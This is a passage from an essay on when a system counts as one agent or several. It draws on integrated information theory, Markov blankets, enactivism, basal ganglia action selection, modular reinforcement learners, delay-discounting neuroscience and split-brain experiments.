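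*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes that earlier versions of the theory allowed subjects to overlap. It also raises the objection that the new rule couldn't choose between a description of the brain in terms of neurons and one in terms of whole lobes if both had exactly the same score.

An exact tie might never happen, but near-ties are a problem too. Suppose Alfie's and Bettie's brains each score 10 and the couple scores 9.9. A slightly better implant raises the couple's score to 10.1. According to the rule, one conscious subject has now replaced two, although hardly anything has changed in either brain. A defender could accept this, since water also freezes at a definite temperature, but the difference between ice and water is easy to observe, and it isn't clear what anyone could observe here.

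The neuroscientist Christof Koch has applied the theory to split-brain patients. Exclusion would be too strict as a rule for counting agents, because a model of the court as an agent and a model of Judge B as an agent can both be useful at the same time, even though she is part of the court.

### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for a boundary in the statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells them nothing more about the inside:

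P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

For a thermostat, the Markov blanket might be the temperature at its sensor and the signal it sends to the heater. The weather affects the thermostat's circuits only through the sensor, so if you know the sensor's reading, also knowing the weather doesn't help you predict what the circuits are doing. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to define the boundaries of living things and minds.

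Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticise this use in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the blanket to show which variables a calculation in a statistical model can ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that treating such a blanket as a real boundary in the world requires further assumptions, because its location depends on which variables the modeller included. Tanabe describes the wider dispute over these assumptions as unresolved.

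We can also draw one Markov blanket around each of the two thermostats in a house, another around both, and another around the whole house. The mathematics doesn't determine which of these blankets contains exactly one agent.

### Systems that keep themselves going

Enactivism, an approach to the mind that starts from how living things sustain themselves, has a more demanding criterion. *What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin, 2022) applies it to groups. A system is autonomous if its processes keep one another going and would run down without one another. A plant's roots, stem and leaves depend on one another in this way. The plant also needs the sun, but the sun isn't part of the system because it doesn't depend on the plant.

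| Group | Autonomous? | Lewis-Martin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| John and Jane, painting their house together | No | If John is injured, Jane can carry on |
| A firm in which John finds the customers and Jane paints | Yes | Each job depends on the other |
| Bystanders who form a human chain to reach a swimmer | Yes | If someone in the middle lets go, the chain fails |
| A university | Yes | Teaching, administration and enrolment all depend on one another |

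List and Pettit deny that the human chain is an agent because it has no single system of beliefs and desires. Lewis-Martin replies that an agent needn't have a mind, and that a short life doesn't disqualify it.

A system can be usefully modeled as an agent even if it isn't autonomous. A warehouse robot that technicians repair and recharge does nothing to sustain itself, but we can still predict its route from its goal. Lewis-Martin's criterion may explain what makes something an individual in its own right. He adds that an agent must also act on its surroundings and have goals or norms.

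In *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (2015), Stapleton and Froese compare groups with different amounts of integration. Simulated birds form a convincing flock if they follow three rules: avoid collisions, match their neighbours' velocity and stay near the centre. But the flock can't adjust these rules to save itself, so it probably isn't an agent. An ant colony comes closer to being one, since it regulates its food supply and temperature, and its members die defending it. A human body is so integrated that it can make its own cells kill themselves, which makes it doubtful that the cells are still agents. Stapleton and Froese conclude that the insect colony, which is more integrated than the flock but less than the body, may be the clearest case of an agent made of agents.

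### Bryson's engineering rule

In *Where Should Complexity Go?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson considers when the designer of a complex system should build several agents instead of one. She says that modules probably belong to one agent if they need extensive coordination in real time, as the controllers for a robot's six legs do.

She starts with animals, which behave in complicated ways but exchange simple signals. One deer couldn't usefully tell another where to put its feet, because it would need constant updates on the other deer's energy and jumping range, and would have to send back detailed instructions in time. It is far easier for each deer to control its own legs and respond to a simple alarm. She argues that designers should likewise keep complicated coordination inside an agent, where they can use ordinary software methods, and keep the messages between agents simple.

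Bryson tested simple signals in a simulation of 16 animals that wanted to groom one another for 14% of their time and also to wander alone. In one version, an animal held still while another groomed it. In a second version, it also held still while the groomer approached. The extra signal didn't significantly shorten the approach, and the animals spent less time grooming. More communication can therefore make coordination worse, though this is a small result from one simulation.

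Tango dancers are a problem for the rule if we use it to count agents. They adjust to each other many times a minute, yet they can want different things and leave separately. Bryson allows for this, suggesting that parts of a system might unite temporarily for a task and presenting her rule as a broad generalisation. The rule is good advice about where to put connections between modules, but it assumes that the modules already share a goal.

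### Two robots with one plan

None of these criteria settles whether an agent model *needs* integration. Suppose an engineer wants two robots to paint a hundred front doors. She gives both the same plan, removes their radios, and sends one to the odd-numbered side of the street and the other to the even-numbered side. They paint every door exactly once. A model of one agent that wants all the doors painted correctly predicts this, though neither robot has affected the other.

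The robots divided the work neatly because one engineer wrote one plan and copied it into both. Their coordination came from that earlier connection, but they didn't need to be integrated while they were painting. Even an earlier connection isn't necessary, as the example of the thermostats with lucky set points showed.

More importantly, borrowed unity fails when something unexpected happens. If one robot breaks down, the other finishes its side and stops, leaving the remaining doors across the road unpainted. A single agent that wanted every door painted, and could see the problem, would cross the road and paint them.

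The robots need enough connection to pass on whatever one has learned that the other needs and the plan couldn't predict, and we can calculate how much that is. Suppose ten householders on the odd side choose red or blue when the robot arrives, and each door opposite has to match. The robot on the even side can't see their choices, so if each colour is equally likely, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten correctly. With ten one-bit messages from the other robot, it could match every door.

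A single agent may need very little causal connection between its parts. Bryson makes the related point that agents sharing most of their code can coordinate with sparse, simple signals, because each already knows what the signal should lead to. Animals of the same species have the same advantage.

### Two autopilots on one rudder

Suppose two autopilots control the same boat, one set to go north and the other south. A fast cable lets each read the other's commands a thousand times a second, and each uses this to cancel whatever the other does. The boat goes nowhere, even though the autopilots are about as tightly integrated as two controllers can be.

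A model with two opposed agents predicts the boat's movements better than a model with one agent that wants to stay put. If a current carries the boat east, neither autopilot resists, because neither has the goal of staying put. If the northern autopilot's motor weakens, the boat heads south.

The lamps also show that the measure records how much the parts affect each other, but not whether they help or hinder. Suppose the left lamp copies the right one, but the right lamp does the opposite of the left. If we treat them as players in a game, the left lamp wins when they match and the right lamp wins when they differ. They go through all four states in turn, so each wins half the time. The pair's present state still reveals its whole previous state, and each lamp alone still reveals nothing about its own previous state. Cutting this pair therefore loses 2 bits, as much as cutting the swapping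 pair.

High integration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for usefully modeling a system as one agent. It usually matters because it lets the parts share information and settle conflicts. The autopilots could use their cable to agree on a destination, but they would also need some reason to compromise.

### Connections through the world

Removing the robots' radios doesn't always disconnect them. If they were carrying a table instead of painting doors, each could feel the table tilt when the other sped up, so the table would transmit signals between them as a cable would.

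Stapleton and Froese describe an extreme case from Froese's own work. Two simulated robots each had a single artificial neuron and could sense each other. A neuron described by one smoothly changing number can't oscillate by itself, because its current value determines whether it rises or falls next, so it can't rise from a value at one moment and fall from the same value at another. Oscillation requires at least two such numbers, and chaos at least three. While the robots interacted, their neurons showed both oscillation and chaos. Each neuron's behaviour depended on a larger system that included the other robot and the space between them.

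People can also coordinate while exchanging very little information. In another study that Stapleton and Froese discuss, separated pairs of people each moved an invisible avatar along a line and felt a touch signal when it met something. They had to find each other while ignoring a stationary object and an exact replay of their partner's movements. Most pairs succeeded in most of their 15 trials, and joint success was more common than success by only one partner. Their clicks often came within a few seconds of each other, although neither could tell when the other had clicked. Stapleton and Froese think the partners may have shared a perspective, but that each kept an individual point of view.

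A shared body can carry much more information between parts of a brain than this. When one part moves a hand, another may see it move, feel the shoulder shift, or hear the hand knock something over. So researchers testing what two disconnected halves of a brain can do separately have to control what each half can see, hear and feel.

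## How an undamaged brain acts as one while its parts compete

The human brain consists mostly of two cerebral hemispheres, and each deals mainly with the opposite side of the body and of the outside world. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and receives touch signals from it, and the right hemisphere does the same for the left hand. Vision also crosses over. If you look straight at a dot, whatever both eyes see to the left of it reaches your right hemisphere first, and whatever they see to the right reaches your left hemisphere first.

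The crossing is partial. Each hemisphere has some control over the shoulder and upper arm on its own side, and each receives sound from both ears. The hemispheres also have partly different functions. The left one produces speech in about 95% of right-handed people and 70% of left-handed people.

A word to the left of the dot therefore goes first to a hemisphere that usually can't speak, yet people read it aloud without trouble. The information reaches the speaking side through the corpus callosum, a bundle of around 200 million nerve fibres. Its rear end, the splenium, carries most of the visual signals. A few smaller bundles also connect the hemispheres. Below the hemispheres is the brainstem, which regulates breathing, sleep and alertness. Surgeons leave it intact when they cut the callosum, so the two hemispheres still share it.

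Many systems in the brain can start a movement, and they all use the same muscles, so something has to choose between actions. The basal ganglia, clusters of nerve cells deep inside each hemisphere, probably help to do this.

### One body, many plans

The spinal cord settles some conflicts between muscles. The biceps bends the elbow and the triceps straightens it, so if both pulled hard at once, the arm would stay still and waste energy. A circuit in the spinal cord usually prevents this by relaxing one muscle when the other tightens.

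Having one body helps an animal act coherently, but only up to a point. An animal with one mouth can't eat and drink at the same moment, but it can walk back and forth between food and water until it collapses. Marvin Minsky describes this danger in *Cross-Exclusion*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Suppose an animal is very hungry and very thirsty, and it always acts on the more urgent need. Its hunger is slightly stronger, so it sets off for the food. After one bite its thirst is stronger, so it leaves for the water, where one sip makes its hunger stronger again. Minsky's remedy is for each need to suppress the others, so that a small lead grows into a large one and lasts for a while.

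Real mice behave as if they had such a remedy. Dohrn (2023), in *Neural study explores how mice decide whether to eat or drink*, describes an experiment with mice that were both hungry and thirsty. Each mouse could lick one spout for liquid food or another for water, both equally easy to reach. The mice took one reward several times before switching to the other at an unpredictable moment. A model of an agent with one goal that occasionally changes would describe these mice well. That kind of model also best fitted the wandering triangle in Orseau and colleagues' experiments.

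### How the basal ganglia might choose

In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia are the vertebrate brain's general solution to this selection problem. One of their arguments is that a central switch needs fewer connections. If each of *n* systems had to inhibit all the others directly, the brain would need *n*(*n* − 1) connections, which is 90 for ten systems and 9,900 for a hundred. With a central switch, each system needs only one connection in and one out, which is 20 for ten systems and 200 for a hundred.

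*Decision-making and action selection in insects* sets out the anatomy behind the proposal. In outline, selection would work like this:

1. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly, and this holds back the circuits that start each movement.
2. Systems across the brain send in signals that favour particular actions. The more urgent the action, the stronger the signal.
3. Each signal reduces the inhibition on its own action. Signals also reach a cluster called the subthalamic nucleus, which raises the inhibition on all actions.
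4. An action goes ahead when the inhibition on it has fallen far enough. The others stay blocked.

*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* gives the example of a diner in Jurassic Park who is enjoying a meal when two velociraptors charge in through the window. To see how the steps produce one movement, suppose that the inhibition on each action is

1 + ½ × (all the signals added together) − 2 × (the action's own signal)

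and that an action goes ahead if its inhibition is zero or below. These numbers are invented, and the real circuit is far more complicated.

| | Signal for eating | Inhibition on eating | Signal for running | Inhibition on running | What the diner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the velociraptors | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 1.15 | Eats |
| After they arrive | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.5 | −0.80 | Runs |

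The signal for eating is the same in both rows because the diner is equally hungry. The strong signal for running blocks eating by raising the inhibition on everything else. The hunger system doesn't have to evaluate whether running is a good idea or contain any information about velociraptors.

A person who tried to run and eat at the same time would do both badly, so a good selector has to do more than find the strongest signal. According to *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, it must also give the winning action full use of the muscles, keep the losing ones from distorting the movement, and switch cleanly between actions.

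The proposal is still a hypothesis. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020) note in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* that researchers disagree about which nuclei and pathways select actions. Encouragingly, their model of a monkey's basal ganglia could select actions after they fitted it to anatomical data and recordings of activity at rest. Evidence from brain surgery is harder to reconcile with the proposal. Surgeons sometimes treat Parkinson's disease by destroying part of the basal ganglia's output. If those cells alone held back unwanted actions, the patients should be overwhelmed by unwanted movements, but many move better than before.

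Choosing between actions may not need a specialised switch. The computer scientist Mark Humphrys programmed a simulated creature with two competing agents, "Food" and "Hide". Each proposes an action with a certain strength, and the creature takes the stronger proposal. "Hide" always proposes hiding, with the same strength. "Food" usually wins when the creature has no food and loses when it is carrying some, so the creature goes out, finds food and retreats with it. Neither agent contains a plan for foraging, though an observer would naturally credit the creature with one.

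### Why a good design can contain conflict

Natural selection acts on the whole animal, so we might expect it to replace competing parts with a single process that works out what is best. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) consider why it might not in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*. One of their examples is a rat that has met both food and electric shocks in the same place. When hungry, the rat tends to run forward, stop short and hesitate, which seems to waste time compared with calculating whether the food is worth the pain.

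They answer that brains can't do every calculation. They treat behaviour as the output of a computation and limit the complexity of the system that performs it, since nerve cells and their connections use resources. They prove that under such limits the best possible system for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another.

A toy case makes this less surprising. Suppose sweet berries are nourishing, bitter berries are poisonous, and some berries are both sweet and bitter. A rat should eat a berry only if it is sweet and not bitter. But suppose each part of the rat's brain can respond to only one taste.

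| Berry | Sweetness part | Bitterness part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | Pushes for eating | Silent | The rat eats it |
| Sweet and bitter | Pushes for eating | Pushes harder against | The rat spits it out |
| Bitter | Silent | Pushes against | The rat spits it out |
| Neither | Silent | Silent | The rat leaves it |

The rat gets every berry right, which neither part could do alone. In the second row, though, the sweetness part pushes the rat to eat poison. A more cooperative sweetness part wouldn't fix this, because a part that can't detect bitterness has to respond to both kinds of sweet berry the same way. If it stopped pushing, the rat couldn't tell the good berries from the tasteless ones.

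I doubt that the two parts in the toy case are really agents in conflict. Like the conflict between Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, their disagreement might disappear if the sweetness part could detect bitterness. Still, the example shows that opposition between parts is poor evidence that they serve different purposes or that the design is bad.

Livnat and Pippenger later showed, in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* (2008), that for almost all tasks, and for a wide range of limits on complexity, the best decision-maker possible within the limit makes systematic mistakes. Counting the possible rules suggests why. Ten yes-or-no cues make 1,024 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for when to act. Networks whose wiring can be described in 1,000 bits can follow at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these rules between them, or about one in 17 million, so for nearly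 any task none of them can follow the ideal rule. An animal that fails a test for consistent choices may still have the best brain possible for its size.

The economist David Jimenez-Gomez (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain*. He treats natural selection as an employer with two employees, an automatic system and a deliberate one. The deliberate system has information that the employer lacks, but its goals can't take account of everything that matters. The employer does best by biasing those goals and limiting the system's self-control. The resulting conflict is part of the best design under these assumptions.

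Minsky gives a more practical reason not to put one part in charge. He was once getting sleepy while working on a problem, so he imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to solve it, and his anger kept him awake. He asks why he couldn't simply have decided to stay awake, and answers that people would soon wear out their bodies if the part of the mind that works could switch off sleep. He adds that a species that could switch off hunger or pain would quickly die out.

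### A learner with four needs

In the berry example, the parts disagreed because each lacked information. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built a system whose parts all receive the same information but have different goals. Their simulated animal lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It has a separate need for each resource, similar to hunger and thirst. The level of each need starts at 0.5, has a target of 5, and falls by 0.004 with every step. The animal sees only the squares around it and has 30,000 steps to learn.

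The researchers compared two kinds of learner, each with about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The single learner is one network, which earns a reward for bringing the four levels closer to their targets overall. The modular learner has four smaller networks, which each receive the same input as the single learner but earn rewards for only one need. Each network scores every direction, and the animal moves in the direction with the highest total. A direction that suits all four needs fairly well can therefore score higher than one that is excellent for a single need.

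Learning programs usually have to make random moves at first to discover what is around them. The single learner did better the longer this period lasted, up to the 10,000 steps that the researchers tried. The modular learner did at least as well as the best single learners with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the networks explore for one another, so that when the need for water takes the animal to a new corner, the other three networks learn what is there.

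In another test, with 50 learners of each kind, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through. The modular learner kept the other three levels near their targets, while the single learner's were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

This second comparison may be less fair than it looks. The single learner's reward is the fall in its total discomfort, which Dulberg and colleagues define as

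√(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴)

where each *d* is the distance of one level from its target. If one level is 2 away and the rest are on target, reducing that distance to 1 earns a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. If another level is stuck 15 away, the same improvement earns only about 0.03. So fixing one level at 20 makes looking after the other needs almost worthless to the single learner. A single learner whose reward was the sum of the four separate rewards would still earn 3. Part of the modular learner's advantage may therefore come from the formula and not from having four networks.

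In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the same researchers extended the work to changing environments and more needs. The modular learners again did better, and the researchers suggest that similar pressures may explain why people so often describe themselves as having several selves.

These networks have a better claim to be subagents than the rat's taste parts, since more information would not end the conflict between them. But a model of one agent that wants all four levels near 5 predicts the whole animal's behaviour well. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars worked out in 2003 when such a group behaves exactly like a single agent. If each part scores moves on the assumption that the group will keep choosing together, adding up the scores leads to the best behaviour for the sum of the parts' rewards. If each part scores moves as if it will make all the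 later choices itself, the group can go wrong. For example, the food network would score the first step of a long walk to food too highly if the water network were going to interrupt the walk. Dulberg and colleagues' networks do score moves this way, but each step of delay halves the weight of a reward, so only the next few steps matter much and the error is probably small.

### One value signal or two

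Neuroscientists have looked for separate valuing systems in people by studying choices between money now and money later. *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* describes a common inconsistency. Someone might prefer €10 today to €12 in two weeks, but prefer €12 in three weeks to €10 in one week. The only difference is that both payments come a week later in the second choice. An obvious explanation is that an impatient system responds only to immediate rewards, while a patient one responds to all rewards.

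In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen reported evidence for this. They scanned the brains of 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier gift certificates and larger, later ones. Several regions, including the ventral striatum (part of the basal ganglia) and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was available that day. Other regions, at the sides of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, were active whatever the delay. People tended to choose the later reward when this second group of regions was relatively more active.

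The trouble is that people also value immediate rewards more. The first group of regions might therefore be responding to value in general. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this in 2007 by offering ten people a series of choices between $20 now and a larger sum after a delay of up to six months. The immediate offer never changed, so any change in brain activity from one choice to the next had to come from the delayed offer. From each person's choices, they estimated how quickly a reward lost value with delay, using the formula

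value now = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

where a higher *k* means more impatience. In the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, activity rose and fell with the value of the delayed reward, at about the rate that the person's own choices implied. If these regions belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen off faster than that.

The formula also shows that one system could produce the inconsistency with the €10 and the €12. If delays are measured in weeks and *k* is 0.105, €12 in two weeks is worth €9.92 now, so the person takes €10 today. If both payments are delayed by another week, the €10 is worth €9.05 now and the €12 is worth €9.13, so the person prefers to wait for the €12. As with the fruit shopper, we can't tell from the choices alone how many valuers there are.

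Later evidence mostly supports Kable and Glimcher's main claim that these regions also respond to the value of delayed rewards. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* cites several earlier studies that found signals of this value in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex. In *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity*, part of the ventral striatum was more active when adolescents chose the larger, later reward, the opposite of what we would expect if it drove impatient choices.

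Immediacy may still have some special effect. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people saw rewards without having to choose between them. The medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum didn't distinguish between delays of 10 and 100 days, which fits McClure's results. But the participants may have ignored the difference because it didn't affect any decision.

Good evidence also suggests that self-control is partly separate from valuing. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt the left prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although the pulses didn't change how attractive they rated the rewards. This is stronger evidence than a brain scan because the researchers tested the effect of changing brain activity. It suggests that the region helps people act on their valuations, rather than containing a second valuation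 system that favors later rewards. *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice* (2024) similarly describes the brain computing value in one stage and comparing the options in another. So several brain systems contribute to a choice, but the case for two competing valuation systems, one for immediate rewards and one for later ones, is weak.

### Whether the brain has separable parts

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa would object to most of this talk of parts. In *The Entangled Brain* (2022), he argues that brain regions have so many connections and take part in so many activities that we can't divide the brain into modules that each do one job. The amygdala, for example, also responds to rewards and affects attention, although people often describe it as a fear centre. Its contribution depends on which other regions it is working with at the time. On this view, the brain is not nearly decomposable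 in Simon's sense, and boundaries such as the one between emotion and reasoning are psychologists' categories rather than divisions in the brain.

This is a serious objection to accounts that assign each side of an inner conflict to a separate brain region. *The modular mind and psychiatry* treats inner conflicts as clashes between mental modules, and gives the example of patients with borderline personality disorder who want both to live and to die. Their conflict is real, but it doesn't follow that one region produces the wish to live and another the wish to die.

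But competition doesn't require separate regions. In 2005 Paul Cisek and John Kalaska recorded from cells in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, while monkeys waited to learn which of two targets to reach for. During the wait, cells for both movements were active, so both plans were present in the same small area of the brain. When a signal identified the right target, the cells for that movement became more active and the others became less active. Similarly, in the mice, activity related to the current goal, food or water, was spread across many regions.

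Pessoa's argument counts against assigning the competing parts to separate places in the brain, but not against competition itself. It also makes subagents harder to establish. If two plans use the same cells at different times, a surgeon couldn't remove one and leave the other. The two hemispheres are a partial exception, because most of the direct connections between them run through a single bundle that surgeons can cut.

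### Swarms and self-government

Dennett accepts that the brain is full of competing parts with no one in charge, so he compares the mind to a termite colony. In remarks quoted in *dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, he goes further and suggests treating individual neurons as tiny agents, which he thinks would help explain how the brain reorganises itself. For example, if someone wears a blindfold for eight weeks, the visual cortex starts to adapt to reading Braille by touch. He considers the self a useful fiction, a character in the story a person tells about what these parts do.

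In *Saving the Baby*, Jenann Ismael accepts that the brain has no inner boss, but thinks that the comparison with termites leaves something out. A person combines information from many sources into one model of the world, which includes the person, and uses that model to decide what to do. A termite colony has no such model. For Ismael, a system governs itself when such a model guides it, which places it between a swarm and a body with an inner boss.

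Suppose one part of a fox's brain stores the location of a henhouse, and another stores the fact that a dog guards it except at noon. If the parts only compete, the fox goes to the henhouse when hunger is stronger and stays away when fear is stronger. To wait until noon, it has to combine the two facts. Neither part has enough information to produce that plan alone, so no method of choosing between their outputs could produce it.

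A defender of Dennett might answer that swarms combine information too. When honeybees need a new home, scouts visit different sites and dance to recruit other bees, dancing longer for better sites. The swarm usually picks a good site even if no bee has compared them all. But the bees are only adding up support for sites that individual scouts have found. They can't combine facts from different scouts into a plan that none of them had thought of. Ismael is right that being able to combine facts this way makes a large difference to what a system can do, and modelling the fox as one agent is useful largely because the fox has this ability.

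She doesn't need all the information to come together in one place. The model could be spread across many regions, as Pessoa would expect, as long as each part of it can affect what the fox does about the others. Having such a model doesn't guarantee coherent action, since the smoker who keeps failing to quit also has an accurate picture of himself.

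## What split-brain experiments show about divided control

Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. They first did this in the 1940s, and today they rarely do it except as a last resort. Some surgeons cut only the callosum, while others also cut some of the smaller bundles that connect the hemispheres. Afterwards, patients generally say they feel unchanged, and they hold conversations and go about their lives much as before. The effects show up mainly when researchers stop the hemispheres from getting the same information.

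### Testing one hemisphere at a time

In a typical visual test, the patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and a picture appears to one side for about a tenth of a second. The patient's eyes don't have time to move to the picture, so only the opposite hemisphere receives it directly. In a touch test, the patient wears a blindfold and holds an object in one hand. The patient then answers with one hand or by speaking. The left hemisphere usually controls speech.

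On an uncrossed trial, the same hemisphere receives the stimulus and controls the answer. On a crossed trial, information has to get from one hemisphere to the other before the patient can answer. Patients have a disconnection syndrome if they succeed on uncrossed trials and fail on crossed ones. Their success on uncrossed trials rules out simpler explanations for the failures, such as a numb hand or misunderstanding the task.

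Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga ran the classic tests at Caltech in the 1960s. Patients could name a picture that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with the left hand. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives the example of a patient who holds a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed. He can't say what it is, but he runs it through his hair when asked to use it.

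*Split-Brain*, a review of the field by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), describes a well-known demonstration involving a patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but couldn't explain why he had drawn it.

### Invented explanations

Other patients do explain what the left hand has done, but they get it wrong. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to choose related pictures from a set. He chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but when they asked him about it, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

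Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, a process that produces a plausible reason for whatever the person has just done. It works from the information the left hemisphere has, which here included the claw and the shovel but not the snow.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent example, TJ, a woman whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Asked to copy patterns with coloured cubes, she couldn't even form a square of four with her right hand and kept making a row of three with one left over. She said something was wrong with her vision. Then she switched to her left hand and quickly made five of the six patterns correctly, which she could hardly have done if her eyesight had been the problem.

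These explanations can mislead anyone who models an agent from what people say about themselves. An observer can find out why the man chose the shovel by changing the pictures, but not by asking him. If he chose it because of the chicken shed, he should choose it again when he sees only the claw. If he chose it because of the snow, he should choose it when he sees only the snow.

### When the hands disagree

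Soon after surgery, some patients' hands work against each other. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Andrew Akelaitis described a patient who would open a drawer with one hand and push it shut with the other. This is the clearest loss of coherence in the split-brain literature, since each action defeats the purpose of the other, as with the heater and the cooler.

Conflicts between the hands seem to be uncommon, and they usually fade within weeks or months. De Haan and colleagues mention only anecdotal incidents in the period after the operation, and say that patients' social behaviour is otherwise ordinary. They add that nobody has systematically observed patients outside the laboratory in much detail, so there is no good figure for how often these conflicts occur.

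The callosum doesn't grow back, so something else must end the conflict. The remaining connections may take over some of the work, or the patient may learn new habits. The hemispheres' shared past also helps. If a man has opened that drawer for forty years to get a spoon, probably no part of his brain has a settled policy of keeping it shut. But the end of the conflict doesn't prove that the hands have one controller, since the two thermostats with no wire between them also stopped working against each other once they had suitable set points.

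### What still crosses without a callosum

Later experiments showed that the classic picture was too simple. De Haan and colleagues list several kinds of visual information that patients can combine across the midline. When a sloping line appears on each side of the dot, patients can accurately judge whether the two lines would join up or run parallel. When a dot flashes on the left and another flashes on the right shortly afterwards, they can tell whether the pair creates an impression of movement. Wherever something appears in view, they can also report its presence and location, by speaking or with either hand.

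This last result suggests that patients in the early studies who said they had seen "nothing" may have meant only that they couldn't tell what the thing was, or couldn't find its name.

Most split-brain patients can't say whether a shape on the left matches one on the right, but a few can. In one study, patients could identify letters on either side with either hand, but mostly couldn't say whether letters on the two sides were the same.

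### Two patients who could answer either way

According to *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017), nobody had measured how much a patient's accuracy depended on matching the hand to the side where the picture appeared. Earlier reports only described the effect, so it could have been absolute or merely large.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients, DDC and DDV, whose brain scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. The researchers ran five experiments over several years, according to Jarrett (2017) in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*. The patients had to detect things, locate them, match their orientation, name them, or match them to pictures. Over many trials, the researchers tracked the patients' eyes and systematically varied whether the patients answered with the left hand, with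 the right hand or by speaking.

Pinto and colleagues found that both patients did far better than chance with pictures anywhere in view, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. If each hemisphere could answer only for the side it sees, the left hand should have done well with pictures on the left and badly with pictures on the right, and the right hand and speech should have shown the reverse. Neither patient showed this pattern. Both still did far better than chance when the researchers counted only answers the patients felt sure about, so lucky guesses or reflexes are unlikely to explain the results.

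The side on which a picture appeared did matter, but its effect depended on the task. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was much better at matching pictures to other pictures when they appeared on the left, and much better at matching them to words when they appeared on the right. This was true whether he responded by speaking or with either hand. Levy, Trevarthen and Sperry had found something similar in 1972 with faces made of two different halves. Patients who matched the face to a picture mostly went by its left half, even when they pointed with the right hand.

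Both of Pinto's patients still failed one classic test: they couldn't say whether two shapes on opposite sides of the dot were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but left a single conscious perceiver, who gets two streams of visual information and can't combine them. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

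Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, set out the argument in two steps. The first is that if a split-brain patient can answer accurately by any means of response, the patient is a single agent. The second is that if the patient is a single agent, the patient's consciousness is unified. There are already rival explanations for the accurate answers in the first step.

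### Cross-cueing

One hemisphere can influence the other through the body, which researchers call cross-cueing. In the simplest kind, the cue is a visible action. *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, on The Brains Blog, gives the example of a patient who can't say the word "key" when it appears on his left. Once he points to a picture of a key with his left hand, he can name it, because he can see what he is pointing at.

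MacKay and MacKay had Joe's hemispheres play a guessing game. A digit appeared on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower guess. Someone who always guesses near the middle of the remaining range needs at most four guesses to find any digit from 0 to 9. Joe arrived at the right digits. The exchange looks like two agents talking, although de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and needed help only with saying it.

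Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, think that subtler signals could explain Pinto's results. The patients had lived for years without a callosum and could have learned to use tiny movements of the eyes or face that an experimenter wouldn't notice. Volz and colleagues cite a patient called LB, who could name any number from 2 to 9 that flashed on his left. His response time rose linearly with the size of the number, and he admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Something marked the moment when his count reached the right number, perhaps a muscle twitch or a signal through the lower brain.

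Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, object that such cues probably carry no more than one bit of information, while most of the 2017 tasks needed more. But LB's trick avoids this limit, though it is slower. If the timing of a single signal also carries information, the signal can pick out one of eight numbers, which takes three bits.

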